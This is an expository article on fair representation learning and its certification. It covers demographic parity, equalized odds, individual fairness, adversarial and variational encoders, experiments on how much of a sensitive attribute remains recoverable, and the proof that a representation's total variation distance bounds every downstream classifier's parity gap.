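# Fair representation learning and its certification: guarantees for a representation and guarantees for the complete model

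## Fairness measures, encoders and the parties who share the work

Fair representation learning is a set of machine-learning methods for transforming data about people so that models trained on the transformed data treat groups of people, or similar individuals, alike. Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013. Later researchers added certificates, which are proved bounds on how unfair the resulting decisions can be.

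Suppose a credit bureau holds the income, debts, payment history, postcode, age and sex of several hundred thousand loan applicants. A mortgage bank, a car-finance company and a few online lenders all want this data, and each will train its own model to predict who repays. The bureau cannot supervise those models and may never see them. It therefore passes each applicant's record through a function and shares only the output, which ideally keeps most of what predicts repayment and very little of what reveals the applicant's sex. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) uses a similar case, in which a credit bureau prepares the data, a bank uses it and a government authority oversees its fair use.

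Deleting the column for sex, or for race if the bureau held one, rarely works, because a model can often predict the deleted attribute from other columns. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings. Postcode is the standard example. Suppose a town has two postcodes, north and south, with 1,000 applicants in each. Group A includes 900 of the applicants in the north and 100 of those in the south, and everyone else belongs to group B. A lender who approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south never looks at group membership, yet approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

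Using neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class is called redlining, and it can happen without any intent to discriminate. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender that builds a credit model from its own data to avoid paying for credit reports. The resulting model gives heavy weight to zip code, a strong proxy for race. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), leaving out demographic fields reduces explicit bias but does not remove the discrimination that comes in through correlated features. Deleting the zip code as well only shifts the problem to other features, because a flexible model can combine a dozen weak clues, none of which looks like a proxy by itself, into a good guess at race or class.

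The bureau applies a function called the encoder, f, which turns a person's data x into a representation z = f(x). The lender receives z instead of x. A representation is often a list of numbers with no plain meaning, though McNamara and colleagues keep it in the same format as the original data so that people who know the field can still interpret it. The lender's model, called the downstream classifier, g, takes z and returns a decision ŷ, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The encoder and downstream classifier together form the complete model, M(x) = g(f(x)), which many papers call the end-to-end model. A single model that turns a person's data into a decision without a separate encoder is also a complete model.

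### Measuring unfairness

The definitions also use a sensitive attribute s, the characteristic with respect to which fairness is judged, and a true label y, the outcome the decision was meant to predict. Here s is either 0 or 1, and y might be 1 if the applicant repays.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe an invented bank that has 8,000 mortgage applications and uses a classifier to select the ones worth a full investigation. Of the applicants, 6,000 are experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 are young workers, of whom 200 do. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which here means they repay on time. The base rates are therefore 33% for experienced workers and 10% for young workers.

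The **demographic parity gap** is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions:

Δ = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

If the bank selects 1,800 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 600 of the 2,000 young ones, both rates are 30% and the gap is 0. If it selects only 200 of the young workers, their rate falls to 10% and the gap is 0.2.

This formula does not use true labels. That suits a credit bureau, which may not know what a future lender will want to predict or have access to that lender's repayment records. But it also leads to the main objection to the measure. Hardt and colleagues, repeating earlier work, point out that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. A bank that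 selected exactly the people who go on to repay would make no errors, but it would take 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young ones, a gap of about 0.23. McNamara and colleagues note, however, that a measure that ignores past decisions may be the better choice where those decisions were biased. The strength of the objection therefore depends a good deal on how much one trusts the labels.

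**Equalized odds** is the requirement that true and false positive rates be the same in each group:

P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0, y = c) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1, y = c), for c = 0 and for c = 1

Suppose the bank selects 1,600 of the 2,000 experienced workers who would repay but only 120 of the 200 young workers who would. The true positive rates are 80% and 60%, so the bank violates equalized odds no matter how it treats the workers who would not repay.

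The perfect selection that failed demographic parity passes this test, since it takes all the repayers and none of the others in both groups. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which drops the condition for c = 0 and so compares only the people who would repay. Bargh and colleagues give a selection rule for their bank that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. It picks 30% of every category: 600 of the 2,000 experienced repayers, 60 of the 200 young repayers, and 30% of the non-repayers in each group. A lottery would also work. They show that when base rates differ, only a classifier that selects at random like this can meet both requirements exactly.

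Both measures compare averages over groups, which leaves room for odd treatment of particular people. **Individual fairness** is the requirement that people whom a stated rule judges similar receive the same or similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the original definition. Their model may involve chance, so M(x) is a probability distribution over decisions. They assume a distance d(x, x′) between 0 and 1 that states how different two people are for the task at hand, and they require, for every pair of people,

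D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here D is a distance between distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With only two possible decisions, this is the difference between the two chances of approval. So if two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

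Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, replace the distance with a yes-or-no rule for whether two people are similar, and require that similar people receive the same decision. In their example, two people are similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and differ by at most α on each numerical attribute. If α is 1,000 for income, two applicants of different races who earn 41,000 and 41,500 and match on everything else must both get the loan or both be refused.

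Dwork and colleagues call access to a suitable distance between individuals one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and expect that in practice it will be only society's best current approximation. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups are already much alike under the chosen distance. If that distance places most young workers far from most experienced ones, a bank can treat every pair of similar applicants alike and still approve the two groups at very different rates.

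### Who does what

McNamara and colleagues divide the work among three parties. The data regulator chooses among these measures and states what counts as fair. The data producer, a credit bureau in their example, builds the encoder and reports the representation's fairness to the regulator and its remaining usefulness to the lender. The data consumer (their "data user"), here the lender, trains a downstream classifier on z and its own labels. Even when one company fills all three roles, they think separating them makes the process more transparent.

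Other authors divide the work a little differently. In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the regulator itself cleans the data before the user may train on it. Dwork and colleagues divide the work between a trusted data owner and an untrusted vendor. In their example, the owner is the advertising network [x+1], which used browsing history, location and shopping habits to sort web visitors into 66 categories. The vendor is the card company Capital One, which used the categories to decide which credit card to show. They propose that the network make its sorting, M, individually fair. Any use Capital One then makes of the categories is fair in the same sense, because applying a further function to the output of M cannot push two people's distributions further apart.

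Some form of that property makes the arrangement attractive when nobody can vouch for the data consumer. The bureau may not know who the consumer will be, since a lender that does not exist yet may license the data in three years for a product nobody has thought of. Or the lender may be known but careless, with an incentive to predict default well and engineers who may never have considered fairness. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) extends the promise to the worst case, a consumer who aims to discriminate. If the representation contains almost no information about the sensitive attribute, even a hostile lender can barely use it to discriminate.

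The promise holds only if the lender decides from z alone. A lender who also has the applicant's postcode from its own application form can put back information the encoder removed. A lender trusted with the full data might make equally fair but more accurate decisions than one restricted to z, and McNamara and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the cost of mistrust.

The regulator's part is not settled. In the United States, the rules on credit discrimination have been changing during 2026. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had ended enforcement of disparate-impact claims, which concern practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on a protected group. In October two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections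 in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A mathematical bound on the demographic parity gap remains true when the rules change, but the bound a regulator wants can change within a year.

### What a certificate has to specify

A certificate is a computed bound on unfairness with a proof that the bound holds under stated assumptions, sometimes with a stated probability. The bureau might publish this certificate: "With 95% confidence, no classifier that uses only these representations has a demographic parity gap above 0.12 on the population from which we drew our 20,000 test records." A certificate that omits any part of that statement is hard to use.

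A fairness guarantee has to specify the object it covers. In the bureau's sentence, that object is the encoder. Ruoss and colleagues certify something narrower, that the complete model gives one particular applicant and everyone similar to them the same decision.

The certificate also has to state which classifiers its bound covers. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) criticises existing methods for giving guarantees only against some prespecified data processors. Jovanović and colleagues similarly criticise certificates that apply only to one mathematical family of classifiers. The bureau has no control over what a lender trains, and such a certificate doesn't cover a lender's model from outside the family. McNamara and colleagues point out that if the evidence for a representation is that some particular model failed to discriminate with it, a consumer has an incentive to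 run the test with a weak model, which will make almost any representation look fair.

A bound computed on one set of applicants may not hold for another. If a lender uses the model on a different population from the one used to compute the guarantee, the difference is called a distribution shift. Even without a shift, the available records are only a sample of the population. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that several earlier methods estimate their upper bounds on the training data. Overfitting can make those estimates too low, so that the representation fails the requirement on new people. Some certificates also rest on assumptions about the shape of the data. Jovanović and colleagues mention one that is valid only if the data follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which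 real loan records may not.

The fairness measure must be stated because a good result on one measure can hide a bad one on another. If a lender approves 4% of one group and 2% of the other, the demographic parity gap is only 0.02, but the second group's approval rate is half the first's, well below the four-fifths ratio in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule. McNamara and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for the ratio. Equalized odds depends on true labels, so to certify it the bureau must know the task and hold labelled examples.

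Luo and colleagues let the user set a threshold ε for the gap and an error probability δ. They seek an encoder for which the gap of every downstream classifier is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the random sampling of the data. With δ = 0.05, a bureau that repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples would get an encoder that breaks the threshold in at most 5% of repetitions. When the data cannot support the requested confidence, their algorithm returns no encoder. Jovanović and colleagues require such a bound to hold for the finite dataset that the producer actually has. A bound on average unfairness over many hypothetical datasets, or one that becomes exact only as the number of records goes to infinity, gives no assurance about this encoder and these 20,000 records. They also want the bound to be informative. A certificate of 1 is correct but useless,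 because a parity gap can never exceed 1. The certificates of Ruoss and colleagues need no error probability, because each is a proof about one fixed person and involves no inference from a sample to a population.

For a fixed encoder f, a **representation-level guarantee** is a bound Δ(g∘f) ≤ T that holds for every downstream classifier g that uses only z, where T is the certified value. An **end-to-end guarantee** bounds the parity gap or some other quantity for the predictions of one complete model M. For example, *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds a model's prediction error over all populations that have equal base rates and lie within a set distance of the training data. In the credit case, the bureau can issue a representation-level guarantee before any lender has trained a model, and the same guarantee applies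 to lenders who arrive later, provided the population has not changed. An end-to-end guarantee requires a finished model, so each lender needs its own and must get a new one after retraining.

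## How fair representations are learned and how much sensitive information remains

To learn an encoder, the bureau adjusts its parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, write the loss that most methods use as a weighted sum:

(1 − γ) · L_class(θ) + γ · L_fair(θ)

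L_class measures how badly a classifier predicts the true label y from z, and L_fair measures how strongly z depends on s. The weight γ ranges from 0, where the bureau trains only for accuracy, to 1, where it trains only for fairness. At γ = 1, an encoder that maps every applicant to the same point minimizes the loss, but its output is useless for prediction. Some methods add or substitute a reconstruction loss, which measures the error in rebuilding x from z and needs no labels.

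In theory the best choice for L_fair is the mutual information I(z; s), the average number of bits of information that z contains about s. It is 0 exactly when z and s are independent, and 1 bit if the two groups are equally large and z always determines the group. The bureau can't compute it from the joint distribution of z and s, because it has only a sample of records. Each family of methods therefore minimises a substitute that the bureau can compute.

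### Prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, set themselves two competing goals: to encode the data as well as possible and to hide membership of the protected group. Their encoder uses K prototypes v₁, …, v_K, which are points in the same space as the applicants' records. It assigns an applicant x to prototype k with a probability that falls with distance, in the notation of the lecture notes by Park, in *Fairness in Learning 2*:

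P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

Training adjusts the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the error in predicting y from the assignment. The second is the error in reconstructing x as the average of the prototypes, weighted by P(k | x). The third is the fairness term, which is the difference between the groups' average P(k | x), summed over all K prototypes. It is 0 when men and women have the same average probability of being assigned to each prototype.

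The guarantee from a fairness term of 0 depends on what the bureau shares. If it uses each applicant's probabilities to draw one prototype at random and shares only the number k, equal average probabilities across groups in the population make z independent of s. Equal averages guarantee much less when the bureau shares the probabilities themselves. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every man has probability 0.5 of the first, while half the women have probability 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the fairness term is 0, yet anyone who sees the probabilities can tell every man from every woman. Cerrato and colleagues read the original method as a random assignment to discrete prototypes, but found that the version in AIF360, a widely used fairness library, returns continuous values that never vary between calls.

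Even with random assignment, averages that match on the training records can differ in the population.

### Adversarial training

A second family replaces the fixed fairness formula with an opponent. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, presented the best-known version, LAFTR, building on a model by Edwards and Storkey. During training, a classifier g stands in for a lender who cares only about accuracy, and an adversary h, which tries to predict s from z, stands in for a hostile one. A decoder can also try to rebuild x from z and s. The networks optimise the same sum in opposite directions:

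minimise over encoder, classifier and decoder, maximise over h: α · L_C + β · L_Dec + γ · L_Adv

L_C is the classification loss and L_Dec is the reconstruction loss. For demographic parity, L_Adv is 1 minus the sum of the adversary's error rates on groups 0 and 1, so it ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for perfect guessing. For example, an adversary that mislabels 30% of the men and 40% of the women scores 0.3. Training alternates between a small step that updates the encoder, classifier and decoder to lower the total loss while the adversary h stays fixed, and a step that updates h to raise it. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label y, and L_Adv counts its errors separately for each combination of group and label.

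Madras and colleagues chose this loss because the score of the best possible adversary is an upper bound on the parity gap of every downstream classifier. The adversary used in training is weaker than that, because it is a single network of fixed size, trained for a limited number of steps against an encoder that changes at every step. A low score can therefore mean either that z contains little information about s or that this network failed to find it. Madras and colleagues note that a data producer who uses a weak adversary will underestimate what a hostile consumer can do.

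Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much demographic information remains after adversarial training. They trained encoders on Twitter messages to predict either whether a removed emoji was positive or negative, or whether the message mentioned another user. During training, they used an adversary to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the emoji task, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, which is about chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 messages not used in training.

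| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In all four settings, the adversary's own accuracy ended near 50%. Adversarial training reduced the attacker's advantage over chance each time, by more than half in the first row but by less than a fifth for gender. Elazar and Goldberg also tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, heavier weights on the adversarial loss, and several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely.

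Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) returned to the mention task in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the attacker did poorly on new messages, both from the same source and from elsewhere, so part of the apparent leak was specific to the original sample. This criticism applies less to the emoji result, where accuracy rose on unseen messages.

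*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information relative to a set V of models that an observer can use. The V-information in a representation z about a sensitive attribute s is how much z reduces the observer's uncertainty about s when the observer may use only models from V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of information but very little that a simple model can use. Adversarial training reduces the information that the adversary's type of network can use, but the lender may choose another type. Computation can also create V-information, although it cannot create ordinary mutual information. For example, if a lender adds the squares and products of the columns of z, a linear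 model that failed to predict s from z alone may now succeed. Jovanović and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, along with Elazar and Goldberg, as evidence that the fairness of representations learned by adversarial methods is often greatly overestimated.

### Variational autoencoders and information penalties

Many researchers who wanted to avoid using an adversary started from the variational autoencoder. This network maps each person's data x to a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and spread, draws z at random from that distribution, and reconstructs x from z. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalizes distributions that differ from a common reference distribution, the prior.

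The variational fair autoencoder (VFAE), by Louizos and colleagues, gives s to the decoder directly, so that z has less reason to carry it. It adds a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To compute the MMD, one calculates a long list of features φ(z) for every person, averages them within each group, and measures the distance between the two averages:

MMD = ‖ mean of φ(z) in group 0 − mean of φ(z) in group 1 ‖

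With suitable features, the MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. But training only makes the MMD small, and a small MMD does not rule out a large leak. Suppose z is a single number, with an even third decimal for all men (0.412, 0.414) and an odd one for all women (0.413, 0.415). Any smooth feature has almost the same average in both groups, so the MMD is close to 0, yet a classifier that uses the third decimal can tell every man from every woman. The random draw in a VFAE protects against this particular pattern as long as its spread is much wider than a thousandth.

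Moyer and colleagues' method, which Cerrato and colleagues call ICVAE, penalises a bound on the mutual information. Because z depends on s only through x,

I(z; s) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | s)

The last term is the information that z gives about x to someone who already knows s. To lower the left side, the encoder should pass on little about x overall, and what it does pass on should still be news to someone who knows the person's group. The KL penalty limits the first term on the right from above. A decoder that rebuilds x from z and s limits the second from below, which gives

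I(z; s) ≤ (average KL penalty) + (average reconstruction loss given s) − H(x | s)

The reconstruction loss is the negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true x. H(x | s) is the uncertainty about a person's record given their group. It does not depend on the encoder, so the bureau can ignore it during training. But without knowing the value of H(x | s), the bureau can lower the bound and still not know how high the bound is.

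Gupta and colleagues' FCRL (2021) starts from the same identity and estimates the last term with a contrastive test. Given z, a network has to pick out the matching x from a batch of people in the same group. This avoids reconstructing whole records, but the result is still an estimate from a finite sample. Jovanović and colleagues place FCRL with LAFTR among the methods whose theory gives a valid bound on the parity gap, but the bound can't be computed exactly, so training has to use an approximation. Luo and colleagues' FRG avoids part of the problem by training the adversary separately after choosing an encoder.

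### Layers that cannot remove information

Cerrato and colleagues argue that many of these networks have a more basic defect. Consider a network without randomness whose layers have the usual form

zⁱ = σ(Aⁱ zⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ), with z⁰ = x

where Aⁱ is a matrix of weights, bⁱ a vector of constants and σ a function applied to each number separately. Suppose σ is one-to-one, so that different inputs always give different outputs, as with the common S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid. Their theorem states that I(zⁱ; s) = I(x; s) at every layer. However the bureau sets γ, the representation contains exactly as much information about s as the original records did.

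The proof relies on the fact that a one-to-one map has an inverse. If no two records share a representation, anyone who knows the encoder can recover x from z, and so can learn from z whatever x reveals. Cerrato and colleagues write this with entropies. A one-to-one map preserves H(x) and the joint entropy H(x, s), and therefore H(x | s), so it also preserves the mutual information H(x) − H(x | s). This argument does not hold as written for continuous data, because rescaling a variable changes its entropy. The conclusion still holds, because processing data never adds information about s. Since x and z are each a function of the other, they must contain the same amount of information about s.

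One of the theorem's assumptions is doubtful, which limits how far it applies to real encoders. Cerrato and colleagues say that the layers stay one-to-one even when z has fewer dimensions than x. That requires the matrix A to be one-to-one as well as σ, and a matrix with fewer rows than columns never is, so the theorem does not hold for narrowing layers in general. Suppose a layer takes income and debts, in thousands, and outputs tanh((income − debts)/100). An applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 10 gets the same z as one with an income of 60 and debts of 20. If only the sum of income and debts revealed the applicant's sex, the layer has removed that information.

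However, something close to it holds for many real datasets. The map A gives two different records the same representation only if it sends their difference exactly to zero. If the records can take only finitely many values, almost no choice of weights does this for any pair. A typical trained network will therefore give different records different representations, though these may differ only in the eighth decimal place.

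Rounding can merge people whom the formula keeps apart. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, the sigmoid of 40 and the sigmoid of 50 are both exactly 1. Cerrato and colleagues therefore exempt representations that use very few bits or sort people into clusters. They also exempt networks that add noise, because two applicants can then produce the same z, so nobody can recover x from z with certainty.

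The theorem also does not apply to the popular ReLU function, which turns every negative number into 0 and so is not one-to-one. Following Amjad and Geiger, Cerrato and colleagues see a different problem with ReLU. When the data are discrete, the mutual information can take only finitely many values, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

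The theorem also assumes that the encoder applies the same map to both groups. An encoder that takes the sensitive attribute s as input can use a different invertible map for each group and make their outputs overlap, as fair normalizing flows do. Subtracting each group's average income from its members' incomes is a simple example.

Finally, the theorem concerns the total information available to an observer with unlimited models. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that two representations related by a one-to-one map are always equally useful to such an observer. A real lender has ordinary software and limited data, so if training has pushed the two groups very close together, the lender may fail to separate them even though the theorem holds. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether an actual attacker can recover s.

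### Recovering the attribute with automated search

Cerrato and colleagues ran that experiment with eight methods on six datasets: criminal records from COMPAS, the Adult income data, a bank's marketing records, German credit data, and US census records from Alaska and Hawaii. For each combination of method and dataset, they made 15 random splits into training and test data and tuned the method's settings on the training part. They then retrained the model at each of eleven values of γ from 0 to 1 and took the output of its second-to-last layer as z. In total, they ran about 225,000 model fits.

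Earlier studies usually tested z by training a few classifiers to predict s. Cerrato and colleagues instead used AutoML, software that automatically searches through model types, settings and ways of preparing the data. They trained it on the representations of the training set and tested it on the rest, which took another 110,000 fits. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, where 0.5 is chance.

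Most of the methods performed about equally well at deciding who gets a loan or a job, and raising γ made their decisions fairer, as intended. Their representations differed much more. The AUC for s approached 0.5 at high γ for VFAE, ICVAE and two methods that convert z to zeros and ones. It stayed well above 0.5 at many or all values of γ for the four methods with deterministic, continuous outputs: an adversarially trained classifier, an invertible network that gathers the information about s in one number and sets that number to zero, a network with an MMD penalty, and the AIF360 version of Zemel and colleagues' prototypes.

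The adversarial classifier is the clearest example of the problem, because its decisions on COMPAS were fair even though AutoML could still recover ethnicity from the representation they used. The theorem no longer applies when ReLU replaces tanh, but this change did not reliably help. One of the two binary methods uses no randomness, so coarse rounding alone seems to be enough.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't prove that it explains the leakage. ReLU networks leaked too, and the AIF360 prototypes may leak only because the software shares probabilities. Cerrato and colleagues also tuned every method for accuracy with γ set to 0, and settings chosen for fairness might have left less of s in z. Still, the deterministic methods as tested produced representations that reveal s, and a bureau that followed the usual procedure of checking only the decisions would have released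 them.

They explain that a network can make fair decisions from a leaky representation because its last step, from z to ŷ, can be weak. Suppose 70% of the men and 50% of the women in the bureau's records repay, and z reveals each applicant's sex. An accurate classifier would approve roughly those shares, a gap of 0.2. A poor classifier that has learned little except that most people repay will approve nearly everyone, so its gap will be close to 0. The developers see that small gap and conclude that the representation is fair. A lender who then trains a better model on the same z gets a gap of 0.2, and a hostile lender who approves every man and no woman gets a gap of 1.

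### Embeddings from large pretrained models

Many data producers now share embeddings from a large pretrained model instead of training an encoder from scratch. An embedding is the list of numbers the model computes for an input, such as an image, a voice recording or a table row. Nobody designed these embeddings to hide s, so the producer has to remove it afterwards or retrain part of the model.

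The cheapest removal is linear. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, changes the embeddings as little as possible while giving both groups the same average embedding. No linear model can then predict s better than a constant guess, at least on the data used to compute the change. De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025), in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*, build a similar idea into the choice of features. Each new feature is a weighted sum Xw of the old ones that maximises

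Cov(Xw, y)² − η · Cov(Xw, s)²

where η sets the price of a linear relationship with s. A covariance of 0 rules out only linear relationships. If every man has the value 0 and the women are split evenly between −1 and +1, the covariance is 0 and the feature identifies everyone. De-Diego and colleagues also give a version with kernels, which penalises nonlinear dependence as well.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on face-image embeddings from four pretrained vision models, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear attacker scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On new people, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the vision model. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903, so a producer who tested only with linear models would have missed almost all of the remaining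 sensitive information.

The next experiment used chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already had treatment. LEACE lowered the best attacker's AUC for detecting the tube from 0.934 to 0.804. The embeddings still carried information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker that also knew the diagnosis scored 0.771. This score is more relevant to equalized odds, which compares people with the same true label. An auditor who looked only at the overall scores could miss the remaining information, since the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886 because patients with a collapsed lung often have a tube. With another method, which subtracts the part of an embedding that the attribute predicts, a neural-network attacker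 distinguished patients with the same diagnosis better than it could with the original embeddings.

Adversarial training on newer embeddings can still leave sensitive information that attackers trained afterwards recover. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove gender from the embeddings that face-recognition systems store. In one variant of the method, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and for men), but attackers trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%. The training penalty in this variant applied to a noisy draw of z, while the system stored the noise-free average. A producer who trains an autoencoder with noise and then publishes the averages takes the same risk, because the noise was part of the protection. In the same study, LEACE reduced a linear attacker's accuracy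 from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network's accuracy barely changed, from 95.8% to 96.0%.

The main version of TEMPER performs better. It trains the classifier on stored representations from earlier steps as well as current ones, to stop the encoder from moving gender information into directions the classifier no longer detects. Öztürk and colleagues measure leakage by the most successful of four types of attacker. With gender leakage at 52.5% or below, TEMPER still recognised 82.4% of genuine matches, against 76.7% for the best earlier method. They also prove that an embedding that identifies a person with certainty cannot be independent of that person's gender, so removing gender information completely must reduce recognition accuracy.

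Results for other kinds of data depend heavily on the attacker. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds an adversary to a pretrained model for tables and reports that the AUC for predicting the sensitive attribute falls from 0.746 to 0.542. The attackers were linear, however, and given He and colleagues' results, a low score from a linear attacker is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), nonlinear attackers consistently recovered more from voice embeddings than linear ones, especially about age. Adversarial training reduced the leakage of gender from these embeddings but was less effective for age and accent. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) extends adversarial training to the internal representations of a large language model that writes summaries. It measures leakage as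 the gap between chance and a classifier's accuracy in predicting which of five racial groups a person belongs to.

Some recent methods move away from using an adversary. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) object that if sensitive information counts as removed when a chosen adversary cannot recover it, the result depends on the type of adversary. Their method computes many random nonlinear features of the representation, finds the directions in which the groups differ, and projects them out. The guarantee still depends on which features are chosen, and Öztürk and colleagues cite earlier work in which a kernel method protected against one nonlinear attacker but not against others. *FairNVT* (2026) splits an image's embedding into a part for the task and a part for the sensitive attribute, and adds Gaussian noise to the second. Its supporting proposition assumes that the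 task part is already independent of s and that the noise completely randomises the other part, but the method only approximates these conditions.

A better attacker may always appear, and Öztürk and colleagues show why testing cannot rule out that a representation still contains information about the sensitive attribute. An attacker's success on new people gives a lower bound on I(z; s), so a score above chance is evidence that some of this information remains. A score at chance gives a lower bound of about 0, which holds for every representation, including one from which a different model could recover the attribute completely.

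## Why a bound on the representation covers every classifier trained on it

The bureau cannot test every model a lender might train, but it can limit the disparity in all of them, because any classifier that treats two groups differently can also be used to guess group membership. Suppose a lender approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Someone who guesses "man" for every approved applicant and "woman" for every refused one is right about 60% of the men and 60% of the women, which is a balanced accuracy of 60%. So if nobody who sees only z can guess sex with a balanced accuracy above 60%, no lender who sees only z can have a demographic parity gap above 0.2.

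### The inequality and its proof

Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of z in the groups s = 0 and s = 1. A downstream classifier g approves some values of z and refuses the rest, so its demographic parity gap is

Δ(g) = | P₀(g = 1) − P₁(g = 1) |

An adversary h also takes z, but its output is a guess at s. Its balanced accuracy is

BA(h) = ½ · [P₀(h = 0) + P₁(h = 1)]

Replacing P₀(h = 0) with 1 − P₀(h = 1) and rearranging gives

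2 · BA(h) − 1 = P₁(h = 1) − P₀(h = 1)

Now take any classifier g and turn it into an adversary. If g approves group 1 more often, let h guess 1 for everyone approved and 0 for everyone refused. If g approves group 0 more often, swap the guesses. Either way, 2 · BA(h) − 1 equals Δ(g). The optimal adversary h* does at least as well as this h, so

Δ(g) ≤ 2 · BA(h*) − 1

Madras and colleagues prove the inequality in this way. McNamara and colleagues prove the same result in terms of error rates and show that no smaller bound would be correct. The optimal adversary is a function of z, so a lender can use its predictions as loan decisions, which produces a gap of exactly 2 · BA(h*) − 1.

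The bound also equals the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Each classifier approves some set of representations, and any set of representations is approved by some classifier, so the largest gap in approval rates over all classifiers equals this distance.

To find h*, consider one value of z at a time. Guessing group 0 there adds ½ · P₀(z) to the balanced accuracy, and guessing group 1 adds ½ · P₁(z). The best adversary therefore picks the group in which that z is more common, a rule that Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, state and prove as a lemma. When z takes separate values, this gives

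BA(h*) = ½ · Σ max(P₀(z), P₁(z)) = ½ + ½ · TV, where TV = ½ · Σ | P₀(z) − P₁(z) |

For continuous representations, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

Madras and colleagues extend their proof from fixed yes-or-no decisions to classifiers that approve each applicant with some probability. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses a more general fact from information theory, the data-processing inequality, under which no processing of z, random or not, can increase the total variation distance between the groups. The bound therefore also covers a lender who sorts applicants into five interest-rate bands, or who computes a score from z and sells it to another company.

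### An example with three values

Suppose the encoder has only three possible outputs, which occur in groups A and B with these probabilities:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

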